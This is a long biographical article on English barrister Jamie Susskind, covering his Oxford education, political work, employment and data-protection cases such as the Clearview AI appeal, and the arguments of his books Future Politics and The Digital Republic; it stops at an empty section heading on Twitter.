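# Jamie Susskind: career as a barrister and author on technology and politics

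## Education, political work and the start of a legal career

Jamie Susskind (born 1989) is an English barrister, a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court and giving legal opinions. He practises at 11KBW in London, mostly in employment and commercial disputes. He has also written two books about technology and political power, *Future Politics* (2018) and *The Digital Republic* (2022), in which he argues that whoever controls digital technology holds political power and should be accountable for it.

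Unlike most barristers who write books, Susskind wrote for general readers rather than other lawyers, and his life before the law helps explain why. He took a degree in history and politics and worked for politicians in Britain and the United States. When he went to Harvard as a fellow, early in his legal career, he was writing about how technological change affects the basic concepts of political theory, according to *Jamie Susskind*, a short profile from the Berkman Klein Center, the university's research centre on the internet and society. His interest as a lawyer shows in a later biography. SCL's *Jamie Susskind* (2020) describes his central concern as a society not yet ready, "intellectually or legally", for the changes that digital technology brings. He has since acted for two of the British regulators that have to deal with those changes.

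His father, Richard Susskind, also writes about law and technology. According to the ABA Journal podcast *The Modern Law Library*, Richard wrote an Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence and law in 1986 and made his name arguing that technology would transform legal services. Jamie's books are about citizens and power, and much less about how lawyers work.

Most public information about Jamie Susskind's early career probably comes from Susskind himself. Barristers' profiles are meant to attract clients, speakers' agencies want bookings, and universities and publishers tend to print the biography they are sent. An achievement listed on five websites may therefore be one statement copied five times. His 11KBW profile deserves more trust than an agency's because a barrister who misleads the public about his qualifications risks trouble with his regulator. Agencies have also circulated more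 impressive claims about his teens and student years that the 11KBW profile omits, and these warrant caution.

### Debating, Oxford and a first book

Susskind went to Haberdashers' Boys' School, a private school in Hertfordshire, and captained its debating team. 11KBW adds that he captained the England schools team and was "at one stage, ranked the best individual debater in the world", but names neither the year nor the body that ranked him. Celebrity Speakers' *Jamie Susskind*, an agency profile, makes the narrower claim that he was the best *schools* debater in the world. The narrower claim is more plausible, given that he was a teenager, but both come from people with an interest in promoting him.

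He then read history and politics at Magdalen College, Oxford. The dates of his awards suggest that he started in 2007. He took a distinction in the first-year examinations in 2008 and finished in 2010 with a first, the highest class of British degree. Magdalen gave him a demyship, its term for a scholarship, in 2008 and 2009. 11KBW lists his degree as an MA, but it was an undergraduate course. Oxford lets its arts graduates convert a bachelor's degree into an MA some years later without further study.

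Susskind won most of his prizes in his last year at Oxford. The university awarded him the William Gladstone Memorial Prize and the Gibbs Book Prize in 2010, and Magdalen College awarded him the Angus McIntyre Prize in 2009 and the Atkinson Prize in 2010. The Oxford Union, the student debating society, gave him its Edward Tomlinson Memorial Prize for 2009–2010, which according to Celebrity Speakers rewards the best speech delivered there.

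11KBW also records that his was the "top 1st in university year". This most naturally means that he had the best result of anyone who took history and politics at Oxford in 2010, not the best result in every subject. Legal 500, a directory that ranks lawyers, omits this distinction and says only that he graduated first in his year. Alex Aldridge repeated the claim on the website Legal Cheek in 2018, in *A conversation with barrister Jamie Susskind about his new book Future Politics*, but he had just interviewed Susskind and may well have got it from him or his profile. The college, at least, also appears on a Cambridge page, the Bennett School's *Jamie Susskind*. None of these sources is a class list or a prize register, but there is no particular reason to doubt the result, since Susskind has publicly made this specific claim about a named university for years.

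A year after his finals, Susskind published *Karl Marx and British Intellectuals in the 1930s* (2011) with the Davenant Press, a publisher in Burford, near Oxford. 11KBW calls it an academic monograph but does not describe its argument. Economic depression and the rise of fascism drew many British writers and scientists towards Marx in the 1930s, but Susskind's later biographies don't say which of them he studied or what he concluded. The book appeared so soon after his first degree that it could easily have grown out of undergraduate work, though this is a guess.

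Susskind has written three books, but some counts leave out the short monograph. Aldridge called *Future Politics* his debut, while SCL more exactly called it his first *trade* book, meaning one for the general market. 11KBW credits him with two books in one place and starts with the monograph in another place on the same page.

### Working for politicians, and the Labour Party

Susskind's political jobs overlapped with his degree. According to an author's note carried by Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, he worked for Tony Blair in 2008 and for Senator Edward Kennedy in 2009. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute that interviewed him in 2018, names both men but gives no dates. Blair had stepped down as prime minister in 2007, which fits the Berkman Klein Center's reference to a former British prime minister. Kennedy, a Democrat from Massachusetts, died in August 2009, so Susskind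 must have worked for him in the last months of his life.

It is much less clear what he did for either of them. None of these biographies gives a job title or a length of service, or mentions whether he was paid, and at 19 or 20 an undergraduate could have been doing anything from a summer internship upwards. The author's note includes one detail that could be checked, which is that Kennedy commended Susskind's "outstanding work" in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in the US Congress, but it gives no date for the entry. Such an entry would show that Susskind had worked in the office and that Kennedy was pleased with him, though senators have often used the Record to thank interns and departing staff.

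The Harvard profile identifies the third politician only as "a leader of the Labour Party", probably meaning Ed Miliband. In a 2018 letter, Susskind wrote that he had worked for Miliband "during his candidacy for the leadership". The American Jewish magazine Tablet printed the letter in full under the headline *Jewish Member of Labour Explains Why He’s Leaving the Party*. Miliband won the leadership in September 2010, after a contest that ran through the summer when Susskind left Oxford. If the profile refers to this job, Susskind was working for a candidate who later became leader, and the profile's wording makes the post sound a little grander than it was.

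The same letter is the best evidence for his years as a party activist. He joined Labour as a teenager. At Oxford he was secretary and then co-chair of the university Labour Club, and as a lawyer he sat on the executive of the Society of Labour Lawyers and was deputy chair of Young Labour Lawyers. These are also his own statements, but he signed the letter, addressed it to the party's general secretary and posted it publicly, so former colleagues could have contradicted him.

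In *I left Labour over anti-Semitism. I’m rejoining, but with a heavy heart*, Susskind (2020) wrote that he had resigned from Labour in 2018 because, like most British Jews, he believed the party had become institutionally anti-Semitic, and because he no longer thought anyone who mattered was listening to members like him. By August 2020, with Keir Starmer as leader, he had decided to rejoin. He wrote that Labour still had a problem, but that it now felt possible to help tackle it from the inside.

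### From history graduate to barrister

An English barrister does not need a law degree. Around 2010, aspiring barristers with degrees in other subjects first took a conversion course, the Graduate Diploma in Law, which covered the core subjects of a law degree, including contract, crime, land and trusts, in about nine months. They then spent a year on the Bar Professional Training Course, where they practised advocacy and drafting and learned court procedure.

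Alongside the courses, every would-be barrister must join one of the four Inns of Court, the old London societies to which all barristers belong. The Inns give out scholarships, and only they can "call" a student to the Bar, which makes the student a barrister in name. To practise independently, the new barrister must still complete a pupillage, normally twelve months of supervised work. Pupils spend the first half mostly watching and drafting for a supervisor, and can take their own cases in the second.

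Pupillage usually takes place in chambers, a group of self-employed barristers who share premises and staff. If the members like a pupil's work, they may offer a permanent place. Competition for pupillages is fierce, which is one reason barristers still list student prizes decades later. Chambers and Partners, whose praise is often quoted in barristers' profiles, is a directory and is not connected to any set of chambers.

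Susskind's move from history and politics to the law was not unusual. A media barrister at 5RB, another London set of chambers, studied the same two subjects at York, took the conversion and Bar courses at City University with scholarships from Lincoln's Inn, and was a barrister by October 2012.

Susskind joined Gray's Inn, which gave him the David Karmel Entrance Award in 2012 and the Bedingfield Scholarship in 2013, the year of his call. In 2014 he received the Arden Scholarship and the James Hunt prize for advocacy. 11KBW does not name his law schools, but a full-time student called in 2013 would have taken a conversion course in 2011–12 and the Bar course in 2012–13, and Susskind almost certainly followed that timetable. That leaves roughly a year free after the Miliband campaign, during which the Marx book came out and, according to his profile, he went to China to study kung fu with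 Shaolin monks.

He finished pupillage in 2015 at Littleton Chambers, a London set best known for employment and commercial law. The date comes from Aldridge. An earlier version of his profile, 11KBW's *Jamie Susskind*, written when *The Digital Republic* was forthcoming, contains two details that complicate this sequence.

Susskind's chambers, 11KBW, lists *Ellis v Ratcliff Palfinger* among the cases he argued alone. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, decided the case, and 11KBW quotes the judgment's reference to the "careful analysis" in his written and oral argument. The government's notice of the decision, the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr G Ellis v Ratcliff Palfinger Ltd* (2017), dates the judgment to 17 September 2014. Susskind therefore argued the appeal before he had finished pupillage, and perhaps before he had started it. This need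 not have been irregular, because employment tribunals and the appeal tribunal, unlike the higher courts, let parties choose almost anyone to speak for them. Trainee barristers have long gained their first experience there for that reason, often representing clients who cannot pay. Whether Susskind came to the case that way is unclear. The official date makes this early success better documented than most of his student honours, although the praise is quoted here from his chambers.

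An earlier 11KBW profile also said that Susskind "trained as a public lawyer", but it gave no details, and the current profile omits the sentence. Public law, which governs how the state and its agencies use their powers, was not Littleton's main area of work. Susskind may have done part of his training elsewhere, or the phrase may refer to what he studied.

After pupillage he stayed at Littleton, where he was still practising in 2018, and later moved to 11KBW. He was by then a junior, the Bar's term for any barrister who is not a KC (King's Counsel). Some juniors have thirty years' experience. KC, known as QC (Queen's Counsel) until September 2022, is a senior rank given to leading advocates. In large cases a KC usually leads and one or more juniors work alongside, so a junior's list of cases can include both cases led by someone else and cases the junior argued alone.

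Self-employment also helped Susskind write. A barrister in chambers does not need an employer's permission to take leave, though a long absence means lost fees and possibly lost clients. Susskind took that risk about a year after he qualified to practise on his own, when he began a fellowship at Harvard that ran from 2016 to 2017. He wrote most of *Future Politics* there.

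## Practice at the Bar, from employment disputes to technology regulation

Susskind returned to Littleton Chambers after Harvard and moved to 11KBW in June 2021. The year is inferred, because neither 11KBW's announcement that he had joined on 14 June nor the trade press report, Local Government Lawyer's *11KBW strengthens core practice areas with arrival of three barristers*, gives it. He was still at Littleton in 2018, and 11KBW was advertising him before *The Digital Republic* came out in 2022. Between those dates, 2021 was the only year in which 14 June fell on a Monday, as did 21 June, when another recruit was due to start.

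His new chambers described him as a specialist in High Court employment disputes and tribunal cases, with a "developing practice in information law", which covers data protection, privacy and access to official records. His information law work has since grown to include cases for the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and advice to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

### Team moves and *Dare v Soliman*

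Much of Susskind's High Court work concerns "team moves", in which staff leave together for a competitor and their employer sues. Four of the five examples that 11KBW lists come from insurance and reinsurance, where clients often follow their broker to a new firm, so an employer can lose staff, customers and confidential knowledge at once.

Leaving for a rival is lawful in itself, even if colleagues do the same. An employer that sues must show that someone broke an obligation. Staff owe a duty of loyalty while they are employed, so a manager who secretly recruits the team before resigning may be in breach. Senior people may also owe fiduciary duties, which oblige them to put the employer's interests before their own. Many contracts add covenants that continue after the job ends, such as a ban on working for competitors (a non-compete) or on approaching former clients. English courts treat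 these covenants as void unless they protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and go no further than reasonably necessary.

A twelve-month covenant can expire before an ordinary trial begins, so employers ask for a temporary injunction or an unusually quick trial. They may also seek a "springboard" injunction, which cancels the head start a competitor gained through wrongdoing. Gray (2025) notes in *How Dare they join a competitor* that most of these disputes settle before a final hearing.

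*Dare International Ltd v Stephen Soliman & Anor* went to trial. The judge, Sheldon (2025), described Dare as a London business that trades energy derivatives with its own money. Stephen Soliman ran its propane and naphtha desk, and Ashley Hikmet ran its crude oil desk. Under contracts dating from January 2021, each had to give twelve months' notice and then not work for a competitor for another twelve months.

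Dare could shorten the second period by putting a trader on garden leave, which means paying him to stay at home during his notice. If it made him work his notice instead, he could not join a rival for two years. Soliman asked about this in February 2021, and Dare's chief executive, Ayman Rahman, replied that Dare intended to keep leavers out for only twelve months. Sheldon found the answer "somewhat ambiguous", but Soliman did not claim that it had misled him into signing.

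Both men wanted to work in Dubai. Dare explored opening an office there in 2023, but its senior traders rejected the contracts on offer and the plan failed. Dare's main rival, Onyx, was setting up in Dubai and offered both men jobs. Soliman resigned in November 2023 and Hikmet in February 2024. Onyx had agreed to cover Soliman's legal costs, and any award against him, if Dare sued.

Dare told Soliman to work out his notice. He went off sick soon afterwards, according to Littleton Chambers' *Adam Solomon KC and Matthew Sheridan win for broker*, and several months later Dare ended his employment and sued him. Dare asked the court to enforce the covenants, grant a springboard injunction and find that both traders had broken their contracts and fiduciary duties. It also wanted back the salary it had paid them while they were off sick, arguing that they had been well enough to work.

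In July 2024 the traders promised the court they would obey the covenants, and the court ordered a quick trial. It lasted 13 days that November, with evidence from four medical experts. The trial did not reflect especially well on any of the main witnesses. Hikmet admitted deleting emails that Onyx's chief people officer had drafted for him to send to Dare. Rahman told the court that partnership was never discussed, but on the ninth day Dare itself disclosed a message in which Rahman had referred to "partnership deals".

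In his February 2025 judgment, Sheldon upheld the twelve-month non-competes as no wider than Dare reasonably needed to protect its confidential information, according to 11KBW's *12 month non-compete upheld*. He also found that Hikmet had breached contractual and fiduciary duties. He granted no final injunction against Soliman because, as 11KBW (2025) explained, Soliman's absence from work and his promise to the court had already protected the company. A later hearing was to decide the damages.

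Barristers on both sides reported success. Littleton, Susskind's old chambers, said its members had successfully defended the claims against Soliman, but 11KBW wrote of damages due from "the Defendants", plural. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on what Soliman owed, if anything. Dare clearly won on the covenants, the part of most interest to other employers, and seems to have done better against Hikmet than against Soliman.

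Paul Goulding KC led Dare's team, and Susskind is listed next in the judgment, ahead of two other juniors. By convention that probably makes him the senior junior, but the list of counsel does not show who drafted the arguments or questioned which witness. The case is a rather loose example of a team move, because the two traders had "separately resigned", according to Littleton Chambers' *Charlotte Davies comments on the impact of post termination restrictions*. However, a third senior trader, Thomas Law, left at around the same time, and Sheldon had to consider whether Hikmet had tried to recruit him for Onyx. Dare sued Law as well, and that case settled.

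Susskind also acts for employees. According to his 11KBW CV, he represented senior executives in two multi-week whistleblowing and discrimination cases, *Mele v Angela Mortimer* and *Cowie v Vesuvius*, and won the second. A KC led him in most of the team-move cases on the CV, but in *Potensis v Bennett* he obtained an injunction on his own against an estate agency employee who was breaking his covenants. In a public law case listed in an older 11KBW profile, Susskind and Brian Kennelly QC challenged a decision not to prosecute a neo-Nazi for public order offences, and the Crown Prosecution Service withdrew the decision in response.

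### The Clearview AI litigation

Susskind's best-known technology case is about whether British data protection law applies to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) describes how the company uses automated programs to find and copy pictures of faces on the public internet. Clearview converts each face into a set of numbers and stores the result in a database of tens of billions of images. When a client uploads a photograph, the system returns the faces with the most similar numbers, along with related information. The clients work in national security or criminal law enforcement.

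In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and served it with an enforcement notice over its use of images of UK residents. Castro-Edwards writes in *Clearview AI Inc wins appeal against £7.5m Information Commissioner's Office fine* that the fine followed a joint investigation with the Australian regulator. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Commissioner's decisions, and argued among other things that the Commissioner had no power over it.

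The argument depends on two parts of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. One part extends the law to a company based abroad if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Another excludes certain activities from the law, wherever the company is based. The Commissioner had to win on both points to defeat Clearview.

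In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was sufficiently connected with monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover services to foreign law enforcement and government agencies. It overturned the fine and the enforcement notice (11KBW, *Clearview AI succeeds in jurisdictional appeal before the First-tier Tribunal*, 2023), a defeat for Susskind and Timothy Pitt-Payne KC, who had acted for the Commissioner. The tribunal ruled only on the Commissioner's power to act, not on whether Clearview had handled people's data lawfully.

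The Commissioner, again represented by Pitt-Payne and Susskind, took the case to the Upper Tribunal and won in October 2025. The three judges read the exclusion narrowly. They held that it covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and that a private company does not benefit from it merely because its work overlaps with that of foreign governments. The official summary suggests that the Commissioner had proposed a different reading, so the judges may have relied on reasoning that neither main party had put forward.

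The judges interpreted "monitoring" broadly, holding that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can qualify if someone may later use it to profile a person, even if no human is watching at the time. Clearview had argued that it ran a search engine and did not watch anyone. The judges also held that a company's work can be "related to" monitoring that its customers carry out. Clearview could therefore come under the law both for building the database and for what police forces do with it.

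The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal instead of restoring the fine. The First-tier Tribunal was to accept that the Commissioner had the power to impose the penalties, and decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the penalties were justified. Before it could do so, Clearview got permission in December 2025 to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

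The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, set out Clearview's three grounds, relying on a written argument from Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone itself or that its work is legally "related to" its clients' monitoring, and argues that in any event the law excludes services to foreign states. Privacy International replied that the first ground could settle the whole appeal. If Clearview does its own monitoring, it cannot use its clients as a defence, because it claims no state immunity for its own activities.

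Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026.

If the Upper Tribunal's ruling survives the appeal, foreign companies that collect pictures of people in Britain and sell searches of them will usually have to follow British data law, even if all their customers are abroad. If Clearview wins on the exclusion, companies that work for foreign police forces could escape that law. Privacy International warned in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that governments might then outsource intrusive work to businesses the law doesn't cover. Clearview had argued in the Upper Tribunal that countries should respect one another's core state functions, and that regulating a contractor can amount to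 regulating the government it serves. Even if the regulator wins completely, it will still face the practical problem of collecting a fine from a company in the United States.

### Advice to Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites where users can post to assess and reduce the risk that people in the UK will come across illegal content. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in the UK, and the first service that the regulator, Ofcom, investigated under the Act was an online suicide forum that it has not named. Ofcom said the forum had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK, according to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026).

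On 13 May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of an online suicide discussion forum £950,000 (Ofcom, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom found that the provider had failed to properly assess the risk of illegal content, keep users away from it or limit how long it stayed online, according to 11KBW (2026). Susskind advised Ofcom with Raphael Hogarth and Rita Dias. Legal advice is normally confidential, so his contribution is not public.

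The forum stayed open after the fine. By July it had blocked most but not all visitors from the UK, and Ofcom said it could take no further legal action (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*). That October, Ofcom's online safety director told a House of Lords committee that the regulator can start seeking a court order to restrict a site only while the site is still breaking its duties, and that an unpaid fine is not enough by itself (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Griffiths suggested that Parliament could let Ofcom act in advance against sites that might easily reopen to British users.

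### Arguing for clients, and professional standing

A barrister argues the client's case, so Susskind's Clearview and Ofcom work does not necessarily put the ideas in his books into practice. The Bar's "cab-rank rule" generally requires self-employed barristers to accept suitable work in their field whatever they think of the client. All six barristers for the two main parties in the Clearview appeal belong to 11KBW, three on each side (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). Hogarth, who advised Ofcom alongside Susskind, acts for Clearview against him. Susskind's past clients include Uber. His cases are good evidence of what he knows about employment and data law, but evidence of his opinions on technology has to come from what he publishes under his own name.

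The legal directories rate him well, though less highly than the quotations on his profile suggest. In January 2026 Chambers and Partners ranked him among London juniors in Band 3 (Band 1 is the highest) for both employment and data protection, and in Band 6 for commercial disputes. He had been in the employment rankings for seven years but in the data protection rankings for only one, which fits the order in which his practice developed. 11KBW quotes a comment from the same directory, collected from a lawyer or client, that he is "light-years ahead of his call", meaning far better than his years at the Bar would suggest.

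Susskind won Junior Counsel of the Year at the trade publication *International Employment Lawyer*'s 2026 awards, according to 11KBW. The Legal 500 comments on his profile include a prediction that he will become a KC, but he was still a junior when he appeared in the Court of Appeal in October 2026.

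## The Harvard fellowship and the arguments of the two books

Susskind has set out his opinions on technology in two books, the first of which he worked on during his 2016–2017 fellowship at Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center announced that he would "research and write about the future of political ideas". Many of the other new fellows had narrower plans, such as studying internet memes or getting electronic medical records to work together across the United States. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, whom Susskind was still quoting in 2022, was also a fellow that year.

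He later held a fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to the Bennett School, but its dates are uncertain. LSE's *Future Politics* (2018), the notice for his talk at the London School of Economics in November 2018, listed only Harvard. By September 2020 SCL was listing Cambridge as well, so he probably started there between those dates. A podcast listing on Audible still described him as a fellow of the centre when *The Digital Republic* came out in 2022, though podcasts often copy old biographies.

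The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, made him a fellow in its Future of Democracy programme for 2020–2021. It did not announce a particular project for him, but judging by the timing, he may have worked on *The Digital Republic* there. He never became a specialist academic. In a 2022 interview, Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, he described not having to publish within one field as an advantage.

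### *Future Politics* and the car that will not speed

Susskind (2018) begins *Future Politics* with three trends. Computers are becoming capable of things that once seemed to need human creativity or judgment. They are also spreading from desks and phones into buildings, clothes and even bodies, which he calls increasingly integrated technology. Society is becoming more "quantified", as devices record more of what people do, say and feel. He calls the combined result the digital lifeworld. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had used "lifeworld" for the everyday world that people take for granted before they theorise about it, as Varghese (2026) explains in *Jamie Susskind. Future Politics*.

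Susskind's main claim is that technology in such a world exerts power, and he often explains it with a self-driving car. In an emergency, a human driver on the way to hospital can break the speed limit, park illegally and deal with the fine later. A car programmed to obey the limit will not go even a mile an hour over it, as he put it in Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023). He borrows the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's comparison of code to a locked door and ordinary law to a door with a "do not enter" sign, which people can ignore if they accept the consequences.

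He calls this kind of power *force* because it limits what people can do, even when nobody uses violence. A car that cannot speed might well save lives, but people would still have to decide who should write its rules and whether to allow an exception for a passenger on the way to hospital.

The same car is also a means of *scrutiny*, because it records its journeys. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that thirty years ago someone could take the family car to visit a lover or buy drugs and nobody at home would know. People who know they may be found out tend to behave differently, even if nobody has ordered them to. The records also help whoever holds them to work out which rewards or threats will influence a particular person. But Susskind thought it too early to say from the evidence how constant recording would change behaviour, and suggested that some younger people were simply becoming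 less embarrassed.

His third kind of power is *perception-control*. Search engines and news feeds determine which small part of the world a person sees. In Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), he compared this to running a meeting, where the surest way to prevent a change is to keep it off the agenda. He also mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that aimed political messages at individual American voters in 2016. By 2022 he was more guarded about the 2016 campaigns, and said in Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech’s unchecked power* that only some of the claims about the misuse of technology had survived scrutiny.

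Susskind predicted that this power would be concentrated in states and large technology companies. Companies write the code and can add rules of their own, while states can put their laws into code or take over what companies have built. He did not think technology made this inevitable. He told the Centre for Public Impact, in *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), that the economic system around the internet had helped to concentrate power, although many people had expected a network without a centre to spread it widely. His prediction therefore depends on who owns the technology and what the law allows them to do.

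The middle of the book covers liberty, democracy and justice in turn. On liberty, Susskind describes five positions. Digital libertarians think freedom begins where technology ends, and digital liberals want technology designed to leave each person as free as possible. Digital confederalists want people to be able to move between systems until they find one whose rules suit them. Digital paternalists would use technology to protect people from their own bad choices, and digital republicans object to anyone having arbitrary power over others through technology. Varghese reads Susskind as favouring the republicans, so the theory behind his second book already appears in the first.

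Susskind considers how bots affect public debate and whether elections every few years are still the best way to make political decisions. Citizens could vote on policies by phone, lend their vote on a local hospital to a group of doctors and nurses, or even let an AI system vote for them. He told the Carnegie Council that these ideas would horrify many listeners, but that people would have to debate them anyway.

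The chapters on justice cover algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance, and machines taking people's work. Susskind later gave an example of why existing law may not be enough. Facebook had patented a way of predicting whether people would repay a loan by looking at whether their friends repaid theirs. This method might predict defaults quite well without using race, sex or age, so discrimination law, which protects particular groups, would do little to restrict it. Even an accurate prediction would not settle the moral question of whether it is fair to refuse someone a loan because of their friends.

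Cars involve all three subjects. The unsigned Berggruen Institute article *Digital Technology and Government* raises the possibility of speed limits that change with the weather, the traffic and the passenger's identity. Susskind very probably wrote it, since its closing lines closely match the summary of a 2019 essay that Noema, the institute's magazine, lists under his name. He told Democracy Paradox in 2023 that a car might let a careful driver go faster than an accident-prone one, but did not say whether this would be good or bad. Individual limits could be safer than a single limit for everybody, but a manufacturer could use the same software to sell higher limits to richer customers.

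### Artificial intelligence and the end of politics

Susskind's subject in *Future Politics* is the period when particular people still control the technology and others can hold them to account. He told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that the book was not really about "AI overlords taking over the world", which he thought might happen eventually but which has never been his main concern.

*Digital Technology and Government* puts general AI further off, describing it as not "even close", and assumes that separate systems will each get better at a narrow task. This view has dated badly, because a single AI model can now write software, prove theorems and talk about politics. Most of Susskind's argument still holds, since a general system also has an owner who can set its rules. It would fail if the owner lost control of the system, a possibility Susskind largely left aside.

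In the last chapter of *Future Politics*, Susskind asks whether politics itself might end. According to an E-International Relations article on the book, he thought one way this could happen was if a few people gained far more wealth, longer lives and greater mental powers than everyone else. Even here, his worry is mostly about inequality between people.

Susskind has generally opposed slowing AI down. Asked in 2023 whether regulators needed to put the brakes on some uses of it, he said he did not want to hold back its benefits and the real trouble was slow, ill-informed government. He was a little less firm the year before, when he told Bristol Ideas that brakes might just sometimes be necessary before someone released an "earth-destroying technology", though he did not say who would decide when that point had come.

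### From a set of questions to a political position

When *Future Politics* came out, Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that he was "reluctant to give you a definitive blueprint" for an ideal future. He had tried to sketch the arguments that different sides might make. The book does propose remedies, chiefly more transparency and a new separation of powers to stop any one company or government from controlling all the means of force, scrutiny and perception-control. Varghese found these proposals thin. One of the more practical ideas from this period was the algorithmic audit, in which a trusted outsider inspects a company's system and, without publishing the code, certifies that it meets a standard.

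In *The Digital Republic* he argued for one position, digital republicanism, and spent much of the book's 39 short chapters on the institutions it would need, including tribunals, inspectors and certificates. He was still cautious about the details. In 2023 he called his proposals a "menu", and Andrew Kelly, who interviewed him for Bristol Ideas, noted that the book includes a warning that it is not a blueprint. The publisher's summary, which appears in New Books Network's *Jamie Susskind, "The Digital Republic"*, makes the stronger claim that the book offers a "plan".

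In *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy*, Susskind complained in May 2022 that politicians jumped to regulatory solutions before working out what they were trying to achieve. He wanted a political theory first, so that laws on social media and algorithms would have the same purpose.

### The case against market individualism

Susskind began that essay with a vote at Facebook. In 2009 Mark Zuckerberg gave users a say over the site's rules. Three years later at least 667,000 of them voted on a new set of policies, and 88% were against. Facebook adopted the policies anyway, because under the rules it had written, the result would have been binding only if 30% of all users, more than 300 million people, had taken part. It later stopped holding votes.

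Susskind blames an outlook he calls market individualism. On this view, the state should protect property and contracts but otherwise mostly leave technology companies alone, because competition will correct their mistakes and individuals can protect themselves by refusing terms they dislike. Susskind thinks the idea that individuals can protect themselves this way is a pretence. Hardly anyone reads the terms and conditions, those who do cannot change them, and the wording is often too vague to tell them what will happen to their data. He calls this the consent trap, because clicking to agree is supposed to protect users but ends up protecting the company instead.

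A doctor owes a patient a duty of care regardless of any contract between them, because the doctor has more knowledge and power. Susskind asks why the law should treat someone who runs a huge social network more leniently. He also rejects the popular complaint that companies should pay people for their data. He told Bristol Ideas that each person's data is worth little and that people get useful services free in return, which he accepts is a good bargain economically. But he objects that millions of these bargains together give companies power over privacy and public debate that no single user agreed to.

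His alternative comes from republicanism, the old tradition that treats unaccountable power as the main threat to freedom. Roman republicans feared such power in the hands of the state, which they called *imperium*, and in private hands, which they called *dominium*. According to a review of *The Digital Republic* in *Development Education Review*, Susskind bases his theory of freedom on that of the philosopher Philip Pettit, a modern republican who defines freedom as "non-domination". Republicans wanted to abolish the position that let one person treat another however he liked, rather than ask for kinder kings or slave owners.

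Susskind says that people are unfree if they depend on a company's goodwill, even if the company never abuses its power. Someone who thinks freedom means being left alone will see no loss until the company does something to its users. Susskind's view explains why he wants rules for well-run companies as well as bad ones. It also commits him to regulating before anyone can point to a victim, which readers who worry about the cost of regulation may find hard to accept.

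### Four principles and their remedies

Susskind bases his digital republic on four principles. The preservation principle is that the democratic state must survive, and the domination principle is that law should reduce the unaccountable power that technology gives some people over others. The democracy principle is that powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live with them. The parsimony principle limits the state, so that regulation does not simply move unaccountable power from companies to governments.

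Susskind prefers national rules to global ones because of the democracy principle. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but lawful in the United States, and he sees no reason why American ideas about speech should govern French users, or the other way round. He doubts that countries will agree on a world law, and suspects that some companies call for one because they know it will not happen. Large markets can influence the rest anyway, and he points out that German carmakers changed their products to meet California's emission standards. His argument covers only democracies with the rule of law, since a rule that technology should follow national values would otherwise benefit dictators.

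Companies would have to meet enforceable standards, but could often choose how. For example, a regulator might require a social network to have adequate systems for removing false claims about vaccines, without ruling on individual posts. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that he never wanted the state to make such rulings. He preferred something like the duties the British government was then proposing, which became part of the Online Safety Act later in 2023. He admits that "adequate" is vague, but expects regulators and courts to clarify its meaning over time, as they have with other vague legal tests.

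Some products would also need a certificate before people could rely on them. This matters most for AI systems whose individual decisions even their engineers cannot explain. If a recruitment system rejects someone, it may be impossible to say exactly why, but an inspector can test the system on many applicants and see whether one racial group does worse than another. Susskind would also shift the burden of proof to the company once a rejected applicant made a credible claim of discrimination. The company would have to show that its system obeyed the law, and could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. A certificate would be weaker evidence than an explanation, because a system can treat groups fairly on average and still treat one person unfairly.

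People with important jobs in technology would have professional duties too. Companies sometimes say they should regulate themselves as lawyers and doctors do, but Susskind thinks they have misunderstood the comparison, because professional bodies can punish their members. He could himself lose his right to practise for misconduct. He gave Facebook some credit for its Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about posts, but objected that it existed only because Facebook had chosen to create it. A general duty to act with integrity would also cover inventions that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law.

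For the most political choices, Susskind proposes deliberative mini-publics. Organisers would choose a group of citizens much as courts choose a jury, perhaps five people for a weekend or 500 for six months. The group would hear evidence, discuss it under rules that let everyone speak, and recommend a decision to elected politicians. Susskind prefers this to a referendum, in which people can vote without listening to anyone. His main example is Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion. The Irish government put that question to a referendum afterwards, so the example is better evidence that citizens can handle a difficult subject than that an assembly can replace a public vote.

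### Applying the argument to Twitter

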